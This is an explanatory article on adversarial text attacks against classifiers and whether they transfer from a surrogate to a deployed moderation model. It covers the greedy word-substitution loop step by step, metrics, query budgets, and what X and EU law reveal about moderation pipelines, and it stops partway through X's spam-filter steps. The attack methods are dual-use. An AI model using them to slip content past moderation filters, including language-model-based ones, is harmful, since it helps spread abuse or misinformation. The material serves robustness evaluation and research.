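# Transfer of text adversarial attacks when the attacker's feedback model is not the deployed classifier

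## How text attacks work and how transfer is measured

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. It may mark film reviews as positive or negative, file news stories under sport or business, or flag abusive comments on a website for a moderator to review. Most text classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train them on thousands of texts that people have labelled, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its output agrees with the labels.

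A classifier first splits a text into units, which may be single characters, word pieces or whole words. This step is called tokenisation. The classifier then uses the units to compute a score for each category. The scores usually add up to 1, and the category with the highest score becomes the label, so a review that scores 0.93 for "positive" and 0.07 for "negative" is labelled positive. An edit can change the scores a lot without changing the label, so an attacker who sees only the label learns much less from such an edit than one who sees the scores.

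A text adversarial attack rewrites a text so that a classifier mislabels it while people still understand it. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library of such attacks and gives an example. A sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with a score of 99%. An attack program changed "perfect" to "spotless", and the classifier labelled the new sentence negative with a score of 100%.

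The program found "spotless" by submitting candidate wordings to the classifier it was attacking and comparing the scores. This doesn't show what would happen on a website whose operator does not disclose its model, so *VertAttack* (Rusert, 2024) separates two roles. The target classifier is the deployed one, whose decision the attacker wants to change. The feedback classifier is the one whose outputs guide the attack. In a same-model attack, one model fills both roles. Otherwise, the feedback classifier is a surrogate, or stand-in, for the target, and trying the finished text on the target is a transfer attack. An attacker may prepare a text on several surrogates, which form an ensemble if their scores are combined into one.

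### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its learned parameters, so they can calculate which words matter instead of finding out by trial. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) does this with the derivative ∂F_y(x)/∂x_i, where F_y(x) is the classifier's score for label y on text x, and x_i is the i-th word. A large derivative means that a slight change in the word's numerical representation changes the score a lot.

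An attacker with query access can see only a classifier's answers to submitted texts, and each text submitted is one query. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), whose TextFooler attack produced the "spotless" example, assumed an attacker who does not know the architecture, parameters or training data but can submit any text and get back a label with its scores. Some commercial services of the time worked much like this. Li and colleagues show one, ParallelDots, that returned separate scores for positive, neutral and negative. Such services also limited free use. The number of queries an attacker may make is called the query budget. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) used a budget of 200 queries for generating training examples and 2,000 for thorough testing.

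An attacker with no access to the target prepares the text on a surrogate and then tries it on the target. *Going Further* (2023), a study of image classifiers, notes that crafting such an attack takes no queries to the target. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes the usual way to get a surrogate, which is to train one on auxiliary data, meaning outside texts with labels. The attacker can query this surrogate without limit and inspect its internals, but still can't see how the target would label the text.

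Some writers use "black-box attack" for an attacker who queries the target thousands of times, and others use it for an attacker who never queries the target, so readers have to check the experiment to know which is meant.

### The greedy loop

Morris and colleagues break every attack into four parts: a goal (usually any wrong label), a set of constraints on the edited text, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that chooses among them. Of the sixteen published attacks in their library in 2020, eight used the same search method, a greedy search that ranks words by importance. A greedy search takes the step that looks best at each point and does not undo it later.

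1. Submit the original text and record the score for its correct label. If the classifier already mislabels the text, skip it.
2. Delete one word, submit what remains, and note how far the score falls. Put the word back and do the same with the next, until every word has a value.
3. Pick the word whose deletion lowered the score most.
4. Alter that word in whatever way the particular attack allows, and submit the altered text.
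5. If the label has flipped, stop and keep the text. If not, go on to another word.

In step 2, the importance of a word w in a text X with correct label Y is the drop in the score for Y when w is deleted, F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w). If deleting w alone changes the predicted label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's score.

In an invented example, a classifier scores the review "a slow but charming film" 0.90 for "positive". The attack deletes each word in turn to see how the score changes. Deleting "slow" raises it to 0.95, while deleting "charming" lowers it to 0.55, the largest drop for any word, so the attack tries synonyms for "charming". "Delightful" gives a score of 0.84 and "winsome" gives 0.46. With two categories, a score below 0.5 changes the label to negative, so the search ends. The attack used eight queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and two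 for the synonyms.

Attacks differ in how they choose which words to change first. TextFooler ranks the words once and works down the list, while Rusert's program scans the remaining words again after each change. Li and colleagues, working with query access, first score whole sentences and start with those that contribute most to the label. For each word, TextFooler considers up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that have a different part of speech or that would make the sentence too different from the original, as measured by a separate sentence-similarity model.

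Longer texts take more queries to attack. Against BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words, 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Other search methods need even more. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) kept TextFooler's constraints but replaced its greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which works on many candidate texts at once and recombines them. Success on short film reviews rose from 91.1% to 95.0%, while average queries rose from 77 to 3,226. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers who edited reviews by hand needed far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 when they succeeded in changing the classifier's label.

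The feedback classifier enters this loop at three points: it determines which word to alter, which alteration to keep, and when to stop.

Jin and colleagues tested how much TextFooler gains from using the model's feedback to choose which words to change. They had it pick words at random but otherwise left the procedure unchanged, including the share of words altered. BERT's accuracy on the attacked film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On news topics it was 80.8%, compared with 12.5%. In a cruder test, Li and colleagues altered a random tenth of the words in each text. This flipped at most 2.7% of labels, on models where their full attack flipped between 80% and 95%. Random edits do very little, so the attack's strength comes from knowing which words a particular model relies on, and a second model may rely on other words.

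The stopping rule also ties the result to one model, though less obviously. If several synonyms flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest in meaning to the original, not the one that lowers the score most. This helps people still understand the text, but it tends to leave the score just past the attacked model's decision threshold. The search on the "winsome" review used only that model's scores and stopped at 0.46, once the label had flipped. A second classifier, trained on the same reviews from a different random start, might well give the review 0.58 and call it positive.

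Research outside text partly supports this reasoning. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) holds that attacks that raise the wrong label's score as far as a fixed limit on changes allows tend to transfer better than attacks that look for the smallest change that works. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), images that one model misclassified with high confidence transferred even to a second model with a built-in defence. The gain may be small, though. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), also about images, cites an earlier finding that requiring higher confidence raised transfer only slightly when any wrong label counted as success. In text, continuing past the first change of label usually means changing more words, and each further change risks altering the meaning.

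### Measuring success and transfer

Studies report the outcome of an attack in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same experiment. Suppose an attacker works on 100 texts. The feedback classifier labels 90 of them correctly before the attack and 10 afterwards, while the target labels 92 correctly before and 55 afterwards. On the feedback classifier, the attack flips 80 texts from correct to incorrect. The target mislabels 40 of those 80 after the attack. It had mislabelled 5 of the 80 before the attack, and all 5 are among the 40.

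| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack, feedback classifier | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Accuracy after attack, target | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| Accuracy drop, feedback classifier | 90 − 10 | 80 points |
| Accuracy drop, target | 92 − 55 | 37 points |
| Attack success rate, feedback classifier | 80 of 90 | 89% |
| Transfer rate, raw | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| Transfer rate, leaving out earlier errors | 35 of 75 | 47% |
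| Target errors relative to feedback-classifier errors | 45 to 90 | 50% |

Accuracy after attack is the share of all attacked texts that a classifier still labels correctly. Because the attacked texts include some that the classifier got wrong from the start, it is useful to report the accuracy drop as well, which is accuracy on the original texts minus accuracy after attack, in percentage points. The target's accuracy drops by 37 points. Thirty-five of the lost texts are among the 80 that flipped the feedback classifier. The other two must be texts that the attack altered without flipping the feedback classifier, but whose alterations happened to make the target misclassify them. A study that restored the original text after each failed attack would report a drop of 35 points.

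The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts that the classifier mislabels, and its value depends on which texts are counted. If the feedback classifier labeled 90 of 100 texts correctly and the attack flipped 80 of those, dividing 80 by 90 gives a success rate of 89%. Dividing the 80 new errors by all 100 texts gives 80%, and counting every wrong label after the attack, including the 10 old errors, gives 90%. Jin and colleagues define their rate as wrong predictions over "the total number of adversarial examples", which could mean more than one of these. Their results show that they divide by the number of texts the model labeled correctly before the attack. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, and the reported success rate was 95.8%, which is the 80.8-point drop divided by 84.3.

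The transfer rate is measured only on the texts that fooled the feedback classifier, and it is the share of them that also fool the target. The raw figure is 40 of 80. The target misclassified five of those 40 before the attack, so the attack did not cause those errors. Removing them from both the count and the total leaves 35 of 75.

The last row of the table divides the target's total errors after the attack (45) by the feedback classifier's (90). The result, 50%, matches the raw transfer rate only by coincidence. The ratio counts errors made before the attack, eight by the target and ten by the feedback classifier, and the two classifiers' errors need not fall on the same texts. A target that had mislabelled 45 texts before the attack and was unaffected by it would produce the same ratio with an accuracy drop of zero.

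Accuracy drop and transfer rate can also differ because they measure different things. Suppose an attack on 100 texts flips only 10 on the surrogate, and 8 of those also flip the target. The transfer rate is 80%, but the target loses only about 8 points of accuracy. An operator who wants to know how much gets past the filter needs the drop, while the transfer rate is the better measure of whether success on the surrogate predicts success on the target.

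A 2019 result shows how much correcting for earlier errors can matter. Jin and colleagues took long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a small convolutional network and gave them to BERT, trained for the same task. BERT classified 90.2% of them correctly, for a raw transfer rate of 9.8%. But BERT had also mislabelled 9.1% of the unaltered reviews. The comparison is not exact, because the transferred set holds only reviews that the convolutional network had originally classified correctly, and BERT probably made fewer errors on those. Even so, most of the 9.8% may be ordinary mistakes. Jin and colleagues described transferability across several models and two tasks as moderate, which is generous for this pair of models.

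Other studies measure transfer differently. *Adversary for Social Good* (2023), on attacks that hide a writer's gender, age or location, takes texts crafted to mislead one model and reports the share that another model misclassifies. When both models are the same, the figures are all above 80% but not all 100%, which suggests that the count includes texts that failed to fool their own feedback classifier. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) counts a text as adversarial if it fools at least two of four models.

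Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used the narrower definition in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. For each source model, they attacked 1,000 test texts, randomly selected 500 of the successful adversarial examples, and measured the percentage that each of the other models misclassified. The transfer rate between two models can depend on which one is the source.

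They also saw that a raw transfer rate depends on both how similar the models are and how easily the target is fooled in general. To separate these, they trained two copies of each target with the same architecture but different random initializations, attacked one copy, and tested the examples on the other. This gives the base transfer rate, which is what an attacker could expect from a surrogate that differs from the target only in its random initialization. In their example, model A has a base rate of 90% and model B has a base rate of 60%. Examples from a third model, C, transfer to A at 70% and to B at 50%. The raw rate is higher for A, but it is 20 points below A's base rate, while the rate for B is only 10 points below B's, so C is in effect the better surrogate for B.

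Subtracting the base rate corrects for how vulnerable a target is to examples from its own twin. Leaving out earlier errors is a separate correction, which excludes mistakes the target would have made without an attack.

### The text must keep its meaning

All these measures compare the classifier's label with the label of the original text, so they give wrong results if the attack has changed what the text means. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, includes a negative review that became positive when an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". A classifier that labels the changed review positive is right, but these measures count that label as an error.

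Word swaps that change a text's meaning distort transfer figures in particular. A swap that exploits a quirk of the feedback classifier may or may not work on other models, but one that reverses the meaning will count as a success against nearly every competent model, because they all classify the new text correctly. An attack that changes the meaning of many texts will therefore seem to transfer very well.

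Researchers check for this by asking people to label a mix of original and altered texts, then measuring how often their answers match the original label. The originals provide a baseline, because people sometimes disagree with the original labels even on unaltered text. Li and colleagues showed workers 500 original texts and 500 altered texts that had misled a classifier, and found 95.5% agreement on the originals and 94.9% on the altered ones. Rusert had three workers vote on each of 100 film reviews, and the majority matched the original label on 81% of the originals and 77% of the attacked versions. Without the originals for comparison, the 77% would look like serious damage rather than a loss of four points.

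The check can also show that an attack failed. When Rusert tried a variant that scattered random letters through the text as camouflage, the accuracy of the workers' majority vote fell to 47%, about what guessing would produce with two labels. At least one of the three workers was right on 83% of the texts, which he found somewhat reassuring, but three people guessing at random would reach 87.5%. This variant should not count as a success, whatever it does to a classifier's accuracy. In the 2021 study of hand-edited reviews, volunteers flipped the classifier's label about half the time, but independent readers found that only 58% of those edits kept the original sentiment, so the valid success rate was closer to 29% than 50%.

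An edit can preserve a text's label without preserving its meaning. A review can lose its joke, subject and grammar and still be clearly negative. Morris and colleagues also point out in their reevaluation that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to distinguish modern from early modern English. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) therefore had annotators assess meaning and label in separate tasks.

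The wording of the question put to human judges also affects the scores. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether TextFooler's sentences were similar to the originals, and the average for short film reviews was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues objected that two sentences that differ by a word or so look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. They asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and the other attack they examined, which used a genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also reports that, for every attack it covers, people on the whole disagreed that the new word kept the meaning, whether or not they saw it in context.

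Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds until judges agreed that the edits preserved meaning, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, and from 93.2% to 5.3% on restaurant and business reviews. So most of the original successes depended on edits that the stricter rules exclude.

They add that these rules need not suit every setting, which seems right for moderation. Readers can usually still understand a misspelt or clumsy comment, and may not care that somebody has tampered with it. A study of moderation therefore doesn't need perfect grammar or invisible edits, but it does need evidence that people would still put the comment in the category the classifier missed.

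## Why attack studies let the attacker query the target

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. Rusert observes that earlier work on text attacks assumes a threat model in which the feedback classifier is the target classifier, and calls results obtained this way "the standard measurement in most attack papers".

Rusert cites three attacks as precedents for his threat model. One, from *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022), replaces words with misspellings that people have used in real online comments. It takes the target classifier as an input and runs the usual greedy search on that classifier's scores. Le and colleagues then measure success against the same classifier. They report rates of about 83% for BERT and 91% for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, counting only texts that the model had labelled correctly before the attack. The other two attacks,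 TextFooler and TEXTBUGGER, work the same way when they have query access.

A larger sample also supports this. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, ran eight published attacks to set up BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors. Seven of the attacks use the target's scores to guide their search. The eighth paraphrases whole sentences without using any scores, then tries the paraphrases on the target.

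Rusert exempts attacks that alter characters, which he says generally take no feedback from a classifier. Some don't, such as those that swap letters for look-alikes at random, but three others query the target: TEXTBUGGER, Le and colleagues' attack, and one of the seven attacks in the BODEGA tests. So his description of the field is right, and if anything, the assumption that attackers can query the target is more common than he suggests.

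### Precedents in computer security

Researchers on spam had already considered attackers with less access. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied spammers who add innocent words to a message to get it past a filter. They distinguished passive attackers, who must guess which words will help without feedback from the filter, from active ones, who can send it test messages. Biggio and colleagues made a similar distinction in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013). Their attacker with perfect knowledge has the target itself, while the one with limited knowledge knows the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The limited attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate and attacks that. Later researchers on text attacks set this distinction aside, although it was available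 to them.

### The reasons for the assumption

One defence is that a safety test should assume a strong attacker. If a classifier holds up against somebody who can submit thousands of texts and read every score, it should also hold up against somebody who can't. This is reasonable, but a same-model attack measures only the worst that one search program found, which may not be the worst case. In the BODEGA tests, averaged over four classifiers, BERT-ATTACK changed the label of 90% of news articles. BAE, which also uses BERT to suggest replacement words, changed 60%, and DeepWordBug, which edits characters, changed 33%. A developer who had tried only DeepWordBug would have thought the classifier much safer than it was. A worst-case test should therefore run several attacks, and should also give them the model's parameters, because white-box access is stronger than query access.

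The model's owner is best placed to do that, having all the access that the assumption grants. Przybyła and colleagues recommend that owners test every content filter before deployment. The owner connects the classifier to the benchmark, picks an attack suited to the number of queries the service would allow, runs it, and reads the successful texts by hand. Such tests can change which model an owner picks. Attacks are scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for changing the label while keeping the text close to the original. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 0.52 against Google's seven-billion-parameter Gemma language model and 0.41 against the much smaller BERT. Gemma was more accurate on ordinary texts, so an owner who had not run the attack would probably have preferred it.

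An outsider's chance of success depends on both the target's weaknesses and whether the outsider's surrogate model shares them. A same-model test assumes the best case for the attacker, in which the surrogate shares them all. Suppose two filters are equally easy for their owners to fool, but one is lightly adapted from a model anyone can download and the other has an unusual design. A same-model test would give them the same score, though outsiders would probably find the first easier to fool.

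Convenience is also a major reason. TextAttack and a similar package, OpenAttack, supply ready-made attacks and a standard way to connect a classifier to them. Rusert used TextAttack for his trained classifiers and to run two rival attacks for comparison. liner-neo's code for *ValCAT*, another of the three attacks he cites as precedents, is a modified copy of TextAttack. Le and colleagues ran their evaluation in OpenAttack, and BODEGA builds on it. BODEGA's users choose an attacker and a "victim" classifier, which both answers the attacker's queries and determines whether the attack has worked. Testing on the same model is therefore the natural default, but convenience is a weak reason to test on that model alone. Checking the finished texts on a second classifier takes one query per text. Rusert allowed his program up to an hour of computing for each text it attacked, so the extra computing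 would be trivial.

Letting the attacker query the target has done little to make results comparable between papers, because the studies differ in so much else. Przybyła and colleagues found that virtually every study of attacks on misinformation detectors had used a different dataset, classifier and attack, and they knew of only one earlier attempt at a reusable benchmark for text attacks in general. A benchmark that fixes the data and the target could also fix a surrogate, which would make transfer results comparable too.

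Some real services also answer queries. Le and colleagues report that their attack cut the precision of the Perspective API, a public service that scores comments for toxicity, to 12%. An attacker can query the target, or something very close to it, if a website acts directly on the scores of a public service or uses a model that anyone can download and run unchanged. A large social network, however, reveals almost nothing about its automatic moderation, as the BODEGA study acknowledges, and its users see at most a decision about their post.

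Another reason is that researchers have to simulate the target. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) point out in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* that testing attacks on a live platform would be illegal in most countries, would break the platform's terms, and could spread misinformation if it worked. This is a good reason to simulate the target, but researchers don't have to let the simulated attacker query it. They can keep a second classifier on the same computer and hide its answers from the attacker until the attack is finished.

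### Limiting the number of queries

Work on misinformation detectors has moved partway towards assuming an attacker with only an outsider's access. BODEGA covers recognising propaganda, checking claims against evidence, detecting rumours, and spotting hyperpartisan news (articles from strongly one-sided outlets). In its "grey-box" threat model, the attacker can't see the model's parameters but does get its training data, a general description of its architecture, and a label and score for any text submitted.

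Przybyła and colleagues defend query access as a compromise. They consider white-box access unrealistic because platforms rarely share their models and probably update them often. They also think it too strict to assume the attacker knows nothing about the model, since many developers adapt the same few public language models. They expect attacks on an adapted BERT to work on other systems built on BERT, though the benchmark's experiments do not test this.

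BODEGA counts queries but does not limit them. One reason it gives is that an attacker who knows the training data could train a surrogate and query it as often as necessary. That is correct, but the answers would then come from the surrogate, which changes what the experiment measures. Unlimited queries to a surrogate can replace unlimited queries to the target only if attacks transfer nearly perfectly between the two, which should not be assumed.

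The 2024 study limits the queries instead. Its attack, TREPAT, uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text, breaks the rephrasings into small changes, and combines them step by step, keeping the five variants that most lower the score for the original label. The usual limit was 50 queries per text. Przybyła and colleagues chose it because social media companies don't disclose how many posts they let a user submit, and outside estimates range from 10 to 100 a day.

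The limit makes a large difference to attacks designed without one. The table gives the share of all texts whose label changed, including any that changed from wrong to right. The figures without a limit come from the BODEGA study and are averages over four classifiers, while those with a limit are for BERT alone, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Task | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT, 50 queries |
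|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 72% | 35% | 39% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 83% | 31% | 44% |
| Rumours | 320 | 62% | 5% | 14% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 90% | 0% | 19% |

BERT-ATTACK begins by ranking the words, so on a 709-word news article it uses up a budget of 50 queries long before it can try a replacement. When Przybyła and colleagues had it take the words in random order, it changed the label of 11% of the articles. A simpler version of TREPAT, which submits whole rephrasings without breaking them up, reached 30%. At 250 queries, a method designed for unlimited access regained its advantage. Which attack works best therefore depends on the query budget, and a comparison made without one is of little use for judging an attacker who can submit only a few dozen texts.

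Two annotators compared successful TREPAT texts with successful texts from the strongest rival attack. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's version better at preserving meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This comparison doesn't show how well TREPAT's texts preserve meaning in absolute terms.

TREPAT still sends every query to the target and gets a score in reply, whereas a user of a real platform would typically see only a decision such as "rejected". Przybyła and colleagues list this as the chief difference between their experiment and a real attack. They kept it on purpose, so that companies that run filters could use the tool but attackers could not. The results therefore show how much a query limit hinders an attacker who can see the target's scores. The smallest limit they tried was ten queries, while an attacker who relies on transfer makes no queries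 to the target.

### Four kinds of access

*Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) offers a more precise way to describe what such an attacker has. Gröndahl and Asokan wanted to protect anonymous writers from profilers, which are classifiers that infer an author's identity, age or gender from their prose. The writer has the attacker's role because they are trying to fool the profiler, which is the target.

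Gröndahl and Asokan's program, ParChoice, generates many paraphrases of a sentence and uses a feedback classifier to pick the one that looks least like the writer's style. They distinguish four kinds of access, based on whether the feedback classifier has the same architecture as the target and whether it was trained on the same data. The examples are from their tests on restaurant reviews, where the profilers predicted the reviewer's gender with 82% or 83% accuracy before the attack.

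| Access | Architecture | Training data | Example | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Same | Same | The target, a convolutional network, picks the paraphrases itself | 49 points |
| Architecture | Same | Different | An LSTM, a network that reads words in order, attacks an LSTM trained on other reviews | 44 points |
| Data | Different | Same | A logistic regression, a much simpler model, attacks an LSTM trained on the same reviews | 39 points |
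| Surrogate | Different | Different | A logistic regression attacks an LSTM trained on other reviews | 36 points |

Gröndahl and Asokan call surrogate access the most realistic of the four kinds of access. In these terms, a same-model attack has query access, and the limited-knowledge attacker described by Biggio and colleagues has architecture access.

In this example, the attacker loses little by moving from the first row to the last. Random paraphrases lowered accuracy by only 12 points, so even the simple surrogate helped the attacker choose better ones. The attacker lost more against other targets. One profiler used features such as word length, punctuation and the share of capital letters instead of the words themselves. Its accuracy on the restaurant reviews fell by 48 points when the attacker used its output to choose the paraphrases, but by 15 under surrogate access. On speeches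 by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, the LSTM's accuracy fell by 47 points under query access, 32 under data access and 23 under surrogate access.

Changes in meaning account for some of these drops. Gröndahl and Asokan judged only 54 of 100 rewritten review sentences to be acceptable paraphrases. After they corrected a sample of 100 by hand, the drop under surrogate access shrank from 36 points for both models to 31 for the LSTM and 26 for the convolutional network.

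Even the surrogate access in these tests was generous. The surrogate was trained on only 15% as much data as the target, but that data came from the same collection of reviews and had the same kind of labels. Someone attacking a website's moderation model may have to guess its categories and where its training texts came from.

The grid also puts the target and a retrained copy of it in the same cell, although the two can behave differently. Yuan and colleagues measured a base transfer rate for this reason. Gröndahl and Asokan tested a retrained copy on longer documents by five authors. Their target was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, each grown with some randomness. They attacked one forest with three methods, then trained a new forest on the same data and tested it on the same documents. The success rates count only documents that the profiler originally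 attributed to the right author.

| Method | Queries the target | Success on the original forest | Success on the retrained forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant-X | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| ParChoice | Yes | 47% | 20% |
| PAN2016 | No | 13% | 20% |

Both methods with query access lost most of their success, and Mutant-X went from first place to last. The change for PAN2016, which had not used the first forest, suggests that differences of a few points in this test are noise and that all three methods ended up about equal. Random forests may be an extreme case, but the advantage from querying disappeared even though the attacker's surrogate had the right architecture and exactly the right training data, which is more than an outsider could normally expect.

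Most research on disguising writing style had relied on query access, and Gröndahl and Asokan concluded that the field should move beyond it. They had worked without query access for single sentences but left whole documents to future work.

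## What websites reveal about their moderation models

Rusert tested his attack on mismatched classifiers because, he writes, websites "rarely share the exact classifier used for moderating texts". He gives no count or source for this, and nobody else seems to have published a count. A count would be awkward to make because counting websites would give a hobby forum the same weight as a social network, while counting posts would let a few large companies determine the result. The result would also depend on how strictly one reads "exact", since a site may name the kind of model it uses without releasing the trained model or the score at which it removes a post.

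Websites very likely do not publish their moderation models in full. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes X, formerly Twitter, as the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation algorithm, and even X has not released enough for an outsider to rebuild its moderation. It is less certain that websites keep secret which model they use, because some have named the service that scores their comments.

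To build a good surrogate, an attacker would want to know the target model's architecture, parameters and training data, as well as how the site preprocesses text and what score triggers removal.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets out what online platforms must tell the public, their users and regulators about moderation. Articles 37 and 40 apply only to very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

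| Article | What the platform must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Terms of service that describe its moderation policies and tools, including algorithmic decision-making and human review | Everyone |
| 15 | A yearly report that describes its automated moderation, with the purposes, indicators of accuracy, possible rate of error and safeguards | Everyone |
| 17 | A statement of reasons for each restriction, including any use of automated means | The affected user |
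| 37 | An independent audit at least once a year | Regulators, and the public in a version the platform may redact |
| 40 | Data for checking compliance and, on request, an explanation of how its algorithms work | Regulators; approved researchers can also obtain data |

A platform can meet the first three duties without naming a model. Article 14 requires it to inform users about its tools, and it can largely do so by saying that both machine learning and human reviewers check posts.

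Article 15 looks more demanding because it requires numbers. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* gives 17 February 2024 as the start date for the yearly reports and lists the accuracy and error rate of automated systems among their contents. According to the article's text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform, so many forums do not have to produce one.

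Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that the word "accuracy" leaves room for poor reporting, since the Act does not specify which texts to measure it on or who decides the right answer. They add that plain accuracy suits this task badly because rule-breaking posts are a small minority. Suppose 10 of 1,000 comments break a site's rules. A filter that never flags anything is useless, but it is right about the other 990, so its accuracy is 99%. A filter that catches 8 of the 10 but wrongly flags 20 harmless comments is right 978 times, so its accuracy is lower, at 97.8%.

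*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a standard form for platforms' reports, which should make them easier to compare. But even a well-defined error rate measures only how often a system fails, and two quite different models can have the same rate.

Article 17 requires a platform that removes or demotes a user's post to send the user a statement of reasons, which gives the rule or law the platform applied, the facts it relied on, and whether it used automation. Platforms also send these statements to a public database, which *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examines both legally and empirically. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes the statements as meant to shed light on moderation systems that are often opaque. However, a statement gives an attacker only a label, without a score, and only after a restriction.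 The Act does not require a statement for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers a good deal of spam.

Published totals don't show enough about how a website moderates. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* used Meta's disclosures to try to understand its automated moderation, but they didn't include enough data. According to the article, counts of what a system did cannot reveal its mistakes, because the system doesn't record them as mistakes. People have to judge the decisions to find them.

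*From Reports to Reality* (2025) checks Instagram's compliance data for consistency and treats mismatches as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance. But even fully consistent data might not show which classifier Instagram uses.

### What Twitter and X released

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code that selects posts for users' feeds. Twitter said it had left out code that would compromise users' safety and privacy or its ability to protect the platform from bad actors, including anything that might undermine its work against child sexual exploitation and manipulation. It also withheld the training data and the model weights (the learned parameters), again citing safety and privacy.

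The release did include training code for four moderation models, which Twitter listed in the accompanying notes. Two detected sexual content, one in images and one in text. The third detected toxic posts, such as insults, and the fourth detected abuse, such as hate speech and targeted harassment. Twitter said it had several more models and rules that it would not publish "because of the adversarial nature of this area".

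Training code without data or weights is of limited use to an attacker, who could build a network of the same design but would have to train it on other posts with other people's labels. Gröndahl and Asokan would call this architecture access. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* makes a similar point about the ranking models from the same release. Their code does not directly specify how to rank posts, because the models learn that from data on users' past behaviour.

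The 2023 code also became outdated. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) says that X never updated it, despite Elon Musk's promises. X published ranking code again in January 2026, but researchers told Engadget that it was little help in understanding how the platform worked.

Another release followed on 13 August 2026. Citing TechCrunch, Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that it was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one and included the parameters that weigh different signals in ranking. X left out the systems that use its Grok language model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying that bad actors could use the information to get around those rules or create spam.

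X's head of product, Keith Coleman, gave a more generous account of the release in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. He said that people could see the systems that filter out content that may break the rules, and could run some of X's systems themselves. Clayton Bax, who read part of X's code for Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026), found that for spam replies, X had published the program that calls a language model and acts on its answer, but not the main prompt, which tells the model what to look for. According to a comment in the code, X excluded prompts "to reduce gameability of the system".

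In a companion piece, *Excluded to reduce gameability* (Onyx Digital Intelligence, 2026), Bax notes that X supplied only a small demonstration version of its ranking model and runs a larger one. He could not confirm that the published code matches what X runs, and argues that nobody outside the company can do so without the production weights. He also concludes that X broke no EU transparency rule by withholding the prompts, because none of those rules requires disclosure of prompts, weights or source code.

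X began testing a tool called Under the Hood on the same day. It lets some users download the labels that X has attached to their account and posts over the past month. Users must have an account more than a year old and at least ten recent posts. In September, X added restrictions made under local laws to the information the tool shows, according to Engadget's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026).

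This is more feedback than most attack studies would predict for a real platform, but it comes late and may be incomplete. Onyx Digital Intelligence infers from the code that X can cut a reply's ranking score to zero without attaching a label if its author has a government badge or a high internal reputation score. A tool that lists labels would show these users nothing. Bax had not seen the tool's output, so this remains an inference.

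### A decision takes more than one model

Bax's reading also shows a moderation pipeline, the steps between a post and a decision about it, in more detail than outsiders usually see. X's code for handling coordinated spam works roughly as follows.

1. A filter decides whether to check a reply at all. It considers the follower count of the person who started the thread, the depth of the thread and the standing of the account that replied.
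2. The program puts the whole thread into a prompt, and a language model returns the posts it suspects.
3. Three hand-written rules confirm or discard the finding.
4. If the finding survives, the program sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label, unless the author is exempt.

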